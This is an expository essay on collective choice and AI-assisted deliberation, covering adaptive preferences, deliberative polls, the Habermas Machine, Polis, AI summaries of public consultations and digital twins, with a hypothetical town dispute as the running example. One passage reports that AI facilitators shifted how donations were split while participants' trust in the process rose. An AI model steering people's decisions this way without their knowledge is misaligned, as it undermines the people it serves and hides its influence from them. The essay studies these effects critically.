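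The philosopher Jon Elster discussed the problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has changed to fit his options without his noticing or choosing it. Elster distinguished this from deliberately learning to enjoy what one can have, as someone who can't afford meat might learn to love cooking lentils. He objected to judging a society only by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, and a government could improve its record by lowering people's hopes.

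Sen had a similar worry about deprivation, and cited a 1944 health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, from the year after a famine in Bengal. About 48% of widowers said they were ill or in "indifferent" health, compared with 2.5% of widows. Widows were among the most deprived people in the region, so it is hard to believe that they were so much healthier. Sen thought they had come to see poor health as normal, though some may simply have been reluctant to complain to an interviewer. Either way, a government that relied on these answers would have sent doctors to the widowers. Sen therefore argued that governments should also look at what people are able to do, such as eat properly and move about freely.

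But officials can easily misuse this argument to dismiss preferences they don't share. Many disabled people rate their lives much higher than others expect, and Oregon's plan drew objections partly because its ratings could reflect others' low expectations. If officials call disabled people's satisfaction a mere adaptation, they may ignore the people who know most about living with a disability. Elster's distinction doesn't help officials much, because they can rarely see how a preference formed. But they can sometimes offer people a real alternative and see whether they still prefer what they had.

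The town won't have that option once it floods the valley. Ten years later, the walkers may say in a survey that they like the lake. Some will have discovered how much they enjoy its birds, and others will have stopped thinking about a place they can't get back. The survey alone won't show how many belong to each group, so the council should at least record what the walkers want before it builds the dam.

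## Can discussion bring conflicting preferences closer to agreement?

Discussion rarely makes everyone agree, but it can make people's rankings fit together well enough for a majority vote to work. John Dryzek and Christian List argued this in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* (2003). They wanted to reconcile results such as Arrow's theorem with deliberative democracy, the view that collective decisions should rest on public reasoning among citizens.

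### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes how discussion might bring preferences closer to agreement in three steps. People first settle on one issue that divides them, such as how to trade off the economy against the environment. They then agree on where each option lies on a line representing that issue. Finally, everyone's preferences become single-peaked along the line, so majority votes can't cycle. The result is a meta-agreement, meaning that people agree on what they are disagreeing about.

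Suppose the town's residents come to see their dispute as being about how much of the valley to give up. Leaving it wild gives up nothing, the housing would cover one side, and the reservoir would flood all of it. The well-owners' and parents' rankings already fit this view. The walkers' ranking doesn't, because they most want the valley left wild but put the reservoir above the housing. If the discussion persuades them to swap those two, housing beats each of the other options by two groups to one, even though no group has changed its first choice.

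But the residents might have settled on a different issue:

| What the dispute is about | Order of the options | Who swaps their second and third choices | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the valley to give up | W, H, R | Walkers | H |
| How many people to bring into the valley | W, R, H | Parents | R |
| Whether to build for water or for homes | R, W, H | Well-owners | W |

The option in the middle wins every time, so a chairman who steers the discussion towards one of these issues can choose the outcome, much as the mayor could by setting the order of the votes. The theory explains how discussion could end a cycle, but it gives no reason to think people will settle on the right issue.

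The economist Jonathan Aldred objected that many disputes don't fit on one line. List replies that weaker patterns also prevent cycles. For example, a cycle can't occur if every set of three options includes one that nobody ranks first, or one that nobody ranks second, or one that nobody ranks last. The town's preferences don't meet even this condition, because each option is one group's first choice, another's second and another's third. Few real disputes are so symmetrical, and in a large electorate a slight leaning towards some rankings is usually enough to make a cycle very unlikely, even without discussion.

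### Thirteen issues, before and after

In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013), List, Luskin and colleagues tested the theory with data from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. The participants then spend a weekend discussing the issue in small groups and questioning experts before answering the same questions again. Six of the polls were about electricity in Texas. The other three were about the British monarchy, Australia's 1999 referendum on becoming a republic, and two local issues in New Haven, Connecticut (its airport and whether neighbouring towns should share property-tax revenue).

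The measure is

S = m / n

where n is the number of people and m is the largest number whose rankings are single-peaked along the same line. If everyone fits, S is 1. In the valley, any line fits two of the three equal groups, so S is 2/3, the lowest possible value for three options when nobody is indifferent. With four options the minimum is 1/3.

Across the thirteen issues, S rose by an average of 0.101, so about ten more people in every hundred fitted a common line after the weekend. The rise depended on how much public attention the issue had already received:

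| Prior public attention | Issues | Average change in S |
|---|---|---|
| Low: electricity policies, tax sharing | 7 | +0.141 |
| Moderate: goals for the electricity system | 3 | +0.116 |
| High: the monarchy, the republic, the airport | 3 | −0.006 |

The largest rise was on tax sharing, from 0.515 to 0.803. The tax-sharing options ranged from full local control to sharing required by the state, so they were easy to put in order.

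People did not generally come to want the same thing. List and colleagues found that people's first choices became more concentrated on only four of the thirteen issues, and that concentration fell slightly on average. Dryzek and List predicted this, and it rules out the simpler explanation that S rose because opinions converged.

The rise was larger among participants who did well on factual questions at the end (0.147, compared with 0.052 for the rest). On the three high-attention issues, S rose among the better informed and fell among the others. Learning may have caused this difference, but people who remember facts about politics may also be quicker to pick up the usual way of framing an issue. The evidence that the discussion itself mattered is better. In New Haven, half the participants discussed the airport first and the other half tax sharing. In both halves, most or all of the rise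 on tax sharing came during the part of the weekend when they discussed it.

The study is weaker evidence that discussion prevents cycles, because all thirteen issues had a majority winner before the weekend as well as after it. The winner changed on eight issues. In two of the Texas polls, for example, energy conservation replaced wind and solar power. If the town has been arguing about its valley for years, the results for the monarchy and the republic suggest that another weekend of argument might not help much.

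### Like-minded groups and louder voices

Discussion can also drive people apart. Sunstein and others have found that groups sometimes take a more extreme position after talking than their members held before, an effect called group polarization. For instance, a mildly conservative group may become strongly conservative. List points out that researchers have mostly seen this in groups whose members already lean the same way, whereas a deliberative poll mixes people at random. The introduction to an interview with James Fishkin, who helped to develop these polls, cites real-world evidence that deliberation can reduce polarization (*Trust in the Demos Isn't Naive*, 2025).

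List also notes that preferences can be both polarized and single-peaked. If half the councillors want no new homes and the other half want 300, they are as far apart as they could be, but they all rank the numbers in between along the same line. This shared ordering addresses the worry about cycles, but it doesn't fulfil the hope that discussion would help the councillors live with each other's views.

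Unequal voice is harder to deal with. In most discussions a few people do much of the talking, and others may keep quiet or go along with the group. If the parents accept the walkers' framing of the dispute because the walkers are more confident speakers, S rises just as it would if good reasons had persuaded them. Deliberative polls use trained moderators to stop anyone from dominating, but moderators and weekend events are expensive, so only a few hundred people can take part.

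### The Habermas Machine

Researchers at Google DeepMind built an AI mediator that gives everyone the same space to state their views. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the procedure, which takes about 15 minutes for each question:

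1. About five people each write a short opinion in private on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the 16 candidates, based on what she wrote. The researchers trained it on rankings by earlier participants.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
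5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each participant privately writes a critique of it. The system uses the critiques to draft revised statements, and the participants rank those too.
7. The participants choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, picks the statement that would beat every other head to head, if there is one. Near-copies of a statement also can't change the result by splitting its support. This is useful because a language model can easily draft the same idea five times, and under Borda's rule duplicates could decide the winner, as the uglier brick houses did.

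The research involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, who received instructions and a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human mediator's 44% of the time. The machine's statements were about 20% longer, but participants still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The system therefore did better than amateur mediators, though a professional might have done better than they did.

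The critiques seem to have helped. In the main experiments, participants chose the revised statement over the original about two thirds of the time. They might have been rewarding their own effort, so the researchers ran another experiment in which some of the second-round statements came from a system that hadn't seen the critiques. Participants ranked these statements lower than the ones that drew on their critiques.

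### Did opinions move?

Tessler and colleagues measured a group's agreement by subtracting the percentage of members on the smaller side of a question from the percentage on the larger side. A group split 80 to 20 scores 60. Scores rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to a net four people in every hundred moving from the smaller side to the larger, since each switch lowers one percentage and raises the other. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

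In a separate experiment, 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without any mediation, and their agreement did not change. This suggests that the group statements had an effect that reading other people's views did not. It doesn't show that the machine works better than conversation, because the participants never talked to each other. Groups also seemed to converge when they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from any good mediator.

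The researchers then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, every group discussed the same nine questions, and the researchers found some evidence of a consistent shift on five of them. Support for trying to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not move. The researchers recorded people's positions only immediately before and after the discussions, so the results don't show whether the shifts lasted.

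To see how the system treated minorities, the researchers used a program that turns text into a list of numbers to place each opinion and group statement on a line between "agree" and "disagree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first group statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques moved the statements towards the minority's view. But a person's position on this line correlated only moderately (0.64) with her own rating of the issue. Outside judges also saw no clear difference in whether the machine's and the human mediators' statements included the minority's view.

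Although the minority got more than its share of the text, the participants themselves moved toward the majority somewhat more often. The majority gained supporters in about 30% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%. That isn't necessarily unfair, since the majority may have had better arguments, but describing a minority's concerns at length doesn't protect its members from losing the vote.

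A statement that everyone endorses may also leave the decision open. All three groups could probably agree that the town needs secure water and more homes and should protect as much of the valley as it can, but the council still wouldn't know what to build. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that people may endorse a statement because it describes their disagreement fairly. They also measured each person's position on a single scale from agreement to disagreement, so we can't tell from their study whether the system would help with a three-way dispute like the town's.

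### Is it deliberation?

The philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg responded to the study in *Science* in May 2025. According to a summary by the research group MINT, *Letter in Science (2025)*, they worried that people may have trusted the system because it seemed objective. This trust could rest on a misunderstanding, because the designers had to choose how to rank the statements and how to tune the models. Different voting rules can pick different winners from the same rankings, so choosing the Schulze method is partly a judgement about what is fair. Participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements, but they may not have known about the choices behind it.

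Palomo Hernández (2025) makes a more basic criticism in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*. Deliberative democrats think that decisions are legitimate when free and equal citizens have debated them in public. In the Habermas Machine's procedure, people write alone, rate statements alone, and never answer each other. Palomo Hernández concludes that the design is based on a very narrow conception of deliberation, overvalues agreement, and reduces people to producing and evaluating opinions. The participants also had no say in what to discuss, because a language model wrote the questions and the researchers screened them.

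Much of this objection is right, and it matters most for legitimacy. A walker who writes 65 words to a computer hasn't had to answer a parent's questions about where his children will live. But the objection is weaker if the system is used for one stage of a longer process, as Tessler and colleagues recommend. They acknowledge that private mediation loses body language and the chance to build relationships, and that their system doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group is misinformed about the rock under the dam, the group's statement may be wrong too. Someone could also deliberately word a submission to bias the statement in their favour.

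A later paper by some of the same researchers, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), assesses the system in more detail. It starts from Fishkin's observation that it is hard for a process to include many people, treat them equally and let them think carefully all at once. Elections do the first two, and deliberative polls do the last two. An AI mediator might manage all three, because it can read far more opinions than a human can, but the researchers think this would take further empirical, technical and theoretical work.

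One of their concerns is that the model that predicts people's rankings may interpret some people's writing less accurately than others'. Some votes in the simulated election would then be wrong, and changing how the system combines the votes could only partly correct for that. People who write in non-standard English may be at particular risk. Participants have some protection because they rank the finalists themselves, but they never see the candidates that the predicted votes eliminated.

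### AI in live discussions

Other researchers have put AI into conversations between people, with mixed results. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes an early experiment in which an AI assistant suggested ways for one person in an online political argument to phrase their messages. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Neither side changed its position on the policy. Better conversations and greater tolerance might still be more useful than a small shift in opinion to a town whose residents have to go on living together after the vote.

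*Beyond Moderation* describes a system that drafts consensus statements between rounds of discussion and suggests what to talk about next. Participants preferred these conversations and their outcomes, and the effects were strongest among people who started with the most extreme views.

The best evidence against expecting much agreement comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 879 participants in groups of three discussed by text chat how to divide real donations between charities, with $7,200 at stake. AI facilitators did not significantly increase consensus, but participants preferred having one, mainly, they said, because the discussion felt more inclusive. However, participation was no more equal than without a facilitator.

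The facilitators also shifted some charities' shares of the money by up to 5.5 percentage points, even though the overall level of agreement stayed the same. Participants reported more trust in the process in the same conditions where this happened. Cohen and Kugelberg's worry therefore looks well founded, at least for live facilitation: people's trust in an AI mediator is poor evidence that it is neutral. A town that used one should compare its results with those of groups without a mediator, as this experiment did.

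AI may be better at preparing people for a discussion than at running one. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), group discussion narrowed differences of opinion in all three conditions tested, but most when participants had first reflected on their views with an AI's guidance. Opinions moved in the same overall direction in all three, which suggests the AI wasn't pushing people towards one side. However, the researchers measured convergence by the distance between the two most extreme opinions in each group, so a single outlier who softened her view could account for much of it.

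Researchers can also compare an AI's influence with that of a good discussion. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six AI models, and compared the changes in their opinions with those in four deliberative polls. They found that the models influenced people substantially. The comparison is useful because it doesn't treat every change of mind as manipulation. Still, an AI could move people in the same direction as a deliberative poll without giving them the same reasons.

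All of these methods take people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, which would let far more people take part if the representatives were accurate. But in the deliberative polls, rankings aligned most among the people who ended up knowing the most, and a resident who sends a representative to the meeting doesn't hear what the other residents say.

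## Can thousands of free-text opinions be summarised without losing minority views?

Software can summarise thousands of written responses and keep the main opinions of large minorities, but it still tends to lose rare views. If the council invites every resident to write in about the valley, its members won't have time to read all the replies, so a person or a program has to decide what they see.

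### Voting on each other's comments

One solution is to let residents vote on each other's comments. Polis, a free program that dates from 2012, works this way. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 conversations held on it. A conversation goes roughly like this:

1. The organiser writes some short statements, typically about 23, and sends people a link.
2. Each participant sees one statement at a time and chooses "agree", "disagree" or "pass". She can't reply to a statement, but she can add her own in up to 140 characters.
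3. The program records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. As *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out, most of the table is usually empty, because most people vote on only a few statements.
4. The program fills each gap with the statement's average vote, places people on a two-dimensional map so that those who vote alike are close together, and divides the map into two to five clusters.
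5. It scores each statement by its support across all the clusters.

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* gives the formula for the score. For each cluster, the program estimates the chance *p* that a member agrees with the statement, and then multiplies these estimates together:

p = (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

score = p₁ × p₂ × … (one term for each cluster)

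The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to one half when nobody in a cluster has voted yet. Suppose 100 residents vote on two statements and form two clusters:

| Statement | Agree in larger cluster (of 70) | Agree in smaller cluster (of 30) | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start building the reservoir this year | 66 | 3 | 69 | 67/72 × 4/32 = 0.12 |
| Repair the mains before building anything | 44 | 20 | 64 | 45/72 × 21/32 = 0.41 |

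A simple count puts the reservoir first. Polis puts the repairs first, because almost everyone in the smaller cluster rejects the reservoir.

*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula also gives members of small clusters more influence. Suppose a town has one cluster of 70 people and another of 30, and two statements each have 60 supporters. The first statement has the support of 60% of each cluster, so it scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 if we ignore the added 1 and 2. The second has the support of everyone in the smaller cluster but only 30 people in the larger one, so it scores 1 × 0.43 = 0.43. Polis ranks the second higher, although most of the larger cluster doesn't support it. Remesh, a similar platform, would rank the first higher because it scores a statement by its support in the least favourable group.

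### Which minorities get a cluster?

The score protects a minority only if the program gives it its own cluster. Suppose there are 30 well-owners, 30 parents and 30 walkers, and every well-owner and walker supports a statement that every parent opposes. If each group has its own cluster, the statement scores 31/32 × 31/32 × 1/32, or about 0.03. If the program puts the well-owners and parents in one cluster, the same votes score 31/62 × 31/32, or about 0.48, so the parents' unanimous opposition lowers the score far less.

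This matters because the clusters depend partly on how Polis calculates them. It updates them during the conversation, starting each time from the previous result. Gelauff recalculated the clusters from the final votes alone and got the same number of clusters in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither result is necessarily right, but an organiser who announces that "the town has two camps" may be reporting an effect of the software's method.

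Blair and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on one set of clusters. For each of the other statements, they divide people into those who agree with it and those who don't, then check whether the statement being scored has support on both sides. The score is the average over all these divisions. In tests on real votes, the rankings changed less than Polis's when votes were missing.

A minority view can also fail to reach other participants. From 2018 to early 2025, Polis showed a statement more often if earlier voters had agreed with it. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported was 121 times as likely to come up next as one that everyone opposed, if the two divided the clusters to the same degree. A bug then removed this preference until July 2026. Organisers can also reject statements. In Gelauff's data they rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though the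 rate in a typical conversation was lower. Many of the rejected statements were probably duplicates or off topic, but Polis doesn't notify participants of what happened to their statements.

### Taiwan and Bowling Green

Polis is best known for a consultation in the 2010s on how Taiwan should regulate the ride-hailing company Uber. Blair and colleagues say it informed national policy on ride-sharing. But Polis was only one of several tools in the consultation, as Gelauff notes, so it is hard to know how much of the policy came from the votes.

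The largest American example is from Bowling Green, Kentucky, where officials were planning for rapid growth up to 2050. The conversation with residents ran from 14 February to 17 March 2025, and about one in ten took part, according to Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents' ideas*. Kentucky to the World's *Civic Imagination Meets AI* reports that 7,890 people contributed 3,940 ideas and responded 1,034,868 times. On average, each participant responded about 131 times, which covers only about 3% of the ideas.

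Google's Jigsaw unit then used a language-model tool, Sensemaker, to sort the ideas into 12 topics and 70 subtopics and write a public report. StateScoop reported almost unanimous support for preserving historic buildings and for attracting more medical specialists so that patients wouldn't have to travel to Nashville. In *What Could BG Be?*, the county's top official told the Bowling Green Daily News that over 80% of the feedback on redeveloping the riverfront was positive.

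Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026) describes the exercise and its results, and planners have sorted the votes by subject to help them write a new comprehensive plan. So far, the clearest effect has been on planning documents, which falls short of a decision to fund a riverfront. A resident can also support more doctors, a new riverfront and lower taxes all at once, so high agreement is weak evidence of what people would choose if they had to give something up.

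### A short list with a guarantee

Polis can only pick out statements that somebody has written. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new ones, and an algorithm to choose a short list that represents the participants in proportion to their numbers. With 100 people and a list of five statements, it works like this:

1. People describe their views in their own words and rate a few example statements.
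2. The model drafts statements that a group of 20 people might all like.
3. The model predicts how well each person would think each draft captures her view, on a seven-point scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally".
4. The algorithm finds the statement and the 20 people for whom the lowest predicted rating is as high as possible. It adds the statement to the list and sets those 20 people aside.
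5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with the remaining people until everyone has a statement.

The guarantee prevents the list from completely leaving out any group that is big enough to deserve a statement and united enough to agree on one. If 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellently" or better, at least one of them gets a statement she rates at least that highly.

This is because all 20 people in the group are still available at the start of the first round in which the algorithm sets any of them aside. The algorithm could therefore choose their statement, with a lowest rating of "excellently". It chooses the option with the highest lowest rating, so everyone it sets aside in that round, including at least one member of the group, gets a statement they rate at least that highly.

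The guarantee is broad, because it covers every statement anyone could write, but it is also modest. The other 19 members may get statements they like much less, and a united group of 15 has no guarantee. A list of ten statements would protect groups of ten, but the council would have more to read.

The proof also assumes that the model always finds the best possible statement and predicts every rating correctly. Fish and colleagues tested the predictions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on statements whose ratings they had hidden from it. Its predictions were off by just under one point on average. Given two ratings that differed, it correctly predicted which was higher 86.7% of the time. In a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) point out that the original guarantee fails when the model makes mistakes, and they prove a weaker one that gets gradually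 worse as the errors grow. Under the weaker guarantee, a group may have to be larger than its fair share, or much less satisfied with its statements, before the algorithm is certain to represent it.

Boehmer and colleagues also limit the list's total length and divide the space in proportion to support. If nine people hold one opinion and the tenth holds the opposite, a list that gives each opinion one sentence misleadingly makes them look equally common. Their method would give the first opinion 90% of the words.

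In a pilot, Fish and colleagues asked 100 Americans about abortion policy and reduced their answers to five statements. They then recruited another 100 people and divided them into five equal blocs, each matched to one statement. 84 people said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is strong evidence that five statements can cover most opinions on abortion, but Americans have argued about abortion for decades and many of the positions are familiar. The method may do worse on a local dispute with less familiar positions, like the one over the valley. A sample of 100 could also easily miss a view held by 1% of the population.

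### Sorting responses to consultations

Governments have also started using AI on ordinary consultations, in which people send written comments and nobody votes on them. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation*, a 2026 review written with the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, covers 50 uses of AI in 22 countries. The most common were sorting and summarising text, answering questions and translating. For example, Lugano in Switzerland transcribed and analysed about 2,500 spoken comments on self-driving vehicles, and Bogotá offers residents a chatbot on WhatsApp. Cambridge in England estimated that AI halved the time it took to analyse comments on a design code. The OECD found its cases by desk research and warns that they may not be typical.

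A consultation with 30,000 responses takes 25 analysts about three months to analyse, according to the OECD. Consult, a tool developed by the British government, generates a draft list of themes from the responses. Officials edit the list, and Consult then labels each response with the themes it mentions.

In 2025 its developers tested it on a Scottish consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The *Scot Gov NSCP Evaluation Report* (2026) gives it an F1 score of 0.76 out of 1 for agreement with expert reviewers. This score combines precision (P), the share of Consult's labels that the reviewers accepted, and recall (R), the share of the reviewers' labels that Consult had found:

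F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If both shares are 76%, for example, F1 is 0.76. Reviewers did not change the labels on 60% of responses. The ranking of themes by frequency was almost the same with Consult's labels as with the reviewers'.

The rankings are a poor test of whether Consult picks up rare views, though the report treats them as the most important result because they drive policy recommendations. Suppose 4,000 people mention safety, 2,000 mention cost, and 50 burn survivors say that a new rule would stop them getting treatment. If Consult misses half of those 50, the ranking stays the same. The OECD also reports that the tool struggled to identify missing themes. The reviewers were correcting Consult's labels, so they may have accepted some they wouldn't have chosen themselves.

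These gaps will matter more as officials read fewer of the responses themselves. After the test, the UK government said it would soon use Consult on major consultations without officials checking every response, although they would still review the themes and how Consult sorted the responses.

The Department for Transport's tool does more to look for unusual views. According to the UK government's *AI consultation analysis tool (CAT) evaluation*, it searches for rare themes, or "golden insights", as well as the main ones. Its developers also compared it with human analysts who hadn't seen its output, which is a fairer test. However, the tool applies a label only if a majority of several models agree on it, as Computer Weekly reports. This should reduce errors, but it could also drop a theme when someone expresses it in a way that most of the models don't recognise.

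### What summaries leave out

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which compared 18 language models, provides the best direct evidence that summaries neglect minority views. For two of its questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions per question and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Another model, trained on human ratings, then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1.

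People who thought they were in a minority got lower scores from every model, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content, such as a claim that tariffs are good because they restart conversations about race. These opinions scored 0.03 to 0.04 lower on average. For opinions picked at random, the gap was at most 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

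The gaps are fairly small, and the scoring model agreed only moderately with human judges (a correlation of about 0.48). The summaries also came from models available in 2025, and newer ones may do better. But the people who felt they were in a minority and the people with unusual arguments overlapped by less than 10%, so one remedy may not help both. The first group often expressed common views hesitantly, while the second often didn't realise their arguments were unusual. A council that searches only for rare arguments would miss most of the first group.

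Asking a model to count how often each view appears before it writes the summary can help it include minority opinions. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) reports that this improves larger models' coverage of those opinions, but helps smaller models less reliably.

Summaries can also keep a person's position but lose the reasons for it. According to *Consult*, the science ministry's record of how the Consult tool works, the tool rewrites themes in neutral language and separately analyses whether people agree with a proposal. The label "effect on the churchyard" could cover both a man who can't bear to see his father's grave flooded and a resident who thinks the graves would be easy to move. Fixed categories lose this kind of detail too. In a survey in *In your own words* (2026), 67% of respondents said that describing their race in their own words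 added something important that the standard categories missed. People from gender minorities wrote 72% more about their gender than other respondents did.

No summary can include the views of people who never responded. In Bowling Green, about nine in ten residents didn't take part, and those who did had chosen to, so even a perfect summary of their comments could be a poor guide to what the town wants. A random sample would help, as it does in deliberative polls. Some researchers suggest that AI models could represent absent people, but that depends on how accurately a model can simulate a particular person.

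### Checking and correcting a summary

In Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, published in August 2026, Beth Simone Noveck proposes five standards for governments that use AI to listen to the public. Summaries should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and connect clearly to decisions. Readers should be able to trace each claim to its sources, and the people described should be able to challenge the summaries.

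Tracing claims is the easiest of these to build. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) tested VoicesView, which summarises comments made at council meetings and cites the originals. After 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used it, the share who felt that local government heard their own voice rose from 28% to 46%, but they were no more likely to believe that public comments influence the council's decisions. The study compared answers before and after use without a control group, so some of the increase may come from taking part in a study. It also measured how people felt about the summaries rather than whether the summaries were complete.

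Citations help a reader catch invented claims, but they don't show which comments the summary left out. To find those, the council needs to link each comment to the part of the summary that reflects it. Staff could then read the unlinked comments first.

The council could also send each resident the sentence meant to represent her view and ask if it is right. Some evidence suggests that corrections help, since the Habermas Machine's statements moved towards minority views after participants criticised the drafts. But this protects only the people who reply, and those who expressed their views hesitantly the first time may be the least likely to complain.

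An audit can check a summary for lost views without relying on anyone to complain. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) treats a summary as an elected committee and checks whether each opinion had its fair share of influence. The researchers took 75 statements from Bowling Green and had an older summarising program, not Sensemaker, choose ten. The selection looked unbalanced when they sorted the statements by topic, and two of their audit methods detected the imbalance without using the topics. However, the auditors have to guess from the similarity of the texts which statements each person would approve of, so the results depend on how they measure similarity.

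### One consensus or several positions?

Some of these systems, such as the Habermas Machine, look for a single statement that everyone can accept, while others report the main positions people hold. Minority views are safer in the second kind, because a system that has to produce one statement can get more support by leaving out whatever people disagree about. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) argues that when people converge on an AI's statement, they may simply find it acceptable, without having taken each other's perspectives into account.

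Polis maps where people disagree, but its consensus score favours statements that no cluster strongly opposes. Gelauff cites a randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice theory than by one from Polis. The trial modestly supports choosing statements so that they cover different groups.

In the valley, a statement vague enough for all three groups to accept wouldn't help the council decide what to build. Three statements, each giving one group's main concern and the share of residents who hold it, would at least show the council who would lose from each option and why.

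## Can a learning system predict what a particular person would want?

A language model can predict many of a person's survey answers, but largely because people tend to give similar answers. It is much weaker at predicting where one person differs from others. This matters to a council that has heard from only one resident in ten and wants to know what the rest think about the valley. Proposals for AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf also depend on predicting what each person would want.

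### Building a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. To build and test one, researchers usually do the following:

1. They interview a person, or give her long questionnaires about her background, personality and opinions.
2. They put the transcript or her answers into the model's prompt and instruct the model to answer as she would.
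3. They ask the model a question whose answer they have left out of the prompt.
4. They compare the model's answer with hers.

Some researchers also fine-tune the model by training it further on many people's answers. A simulated survey sample is a cheaper version that skips the interview. Researchers give the model a few facts about each person, such as age, sex and political party, and treat its answers like poll results.

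A poll only needs correct totals, which are easier to predict than each person's answer. Suppose 60 of 100 residents support a reservoir. A model could predict that total correctly and still be wrong about as many as 80 residents, if it counted all 40 opponents as supporters and 40 of the supporters as opponents.

The best-known early result comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They built AI twins of about 1,000 Americans from two-hour interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. The first version of the study reported a relative accuracy of 85%, which is the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency when they answered the same questions again two weeks later. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their earlier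 answers, a relative accuracy of 85% would mean that the twins matched 68% of those answers.

Dividing by people's consistency is reasonable, since a twin can hardly be expected to match answers that the person wouldn't repeat. But a twin can score well on this measure without capturing anything specific to the person. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, recalculated the score for another set of twins, based on about 2,000 Americans, and got 89%. Giving everyone the average answer to each question scored 93%.

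### The Columbia study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave those twins a harder test. The researchers, most of them at Columbia University, invited the same people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as attitudes towards hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article, which the researchers had registered in advance. Each twin was a copy of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with the person's answers to over 500 earlier questions in its prompt. The researchers measured accuracy like this:

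accuracy = 1 − (gap between the twin's answer and the person's) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Another measure is the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question, which is 1 if the twins' answers rise and fall exactly in line with people's and 0 if there is no such relationship.

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Average correlation |
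|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Model with 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Model with over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Almost all of the improvement over random answers came from the model itself. Adding hundreds of personal answers to the demographic facts did not significantly change accuracy. It raised the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 means the twins' answers account for only about 4% of the variation between people.

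The two measures can give different results because twins can rank people correctly and still get their answers wrong. Suppose two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins answer 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

The digital twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Each twin's answers were also closer to those the model gave from demographic facts alone than to the real person's. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, a news release about the study's publication in *Science Advances*, describes the twins as answering like an average woman instead of a particular one.

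The correlations were weaker on political questions and on questions where one answer looks more respectable than another. Twins were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes, or political views far from the centre. A council that relied on twins would therefore tend to misjudge its poorer residents more than its richer ones.

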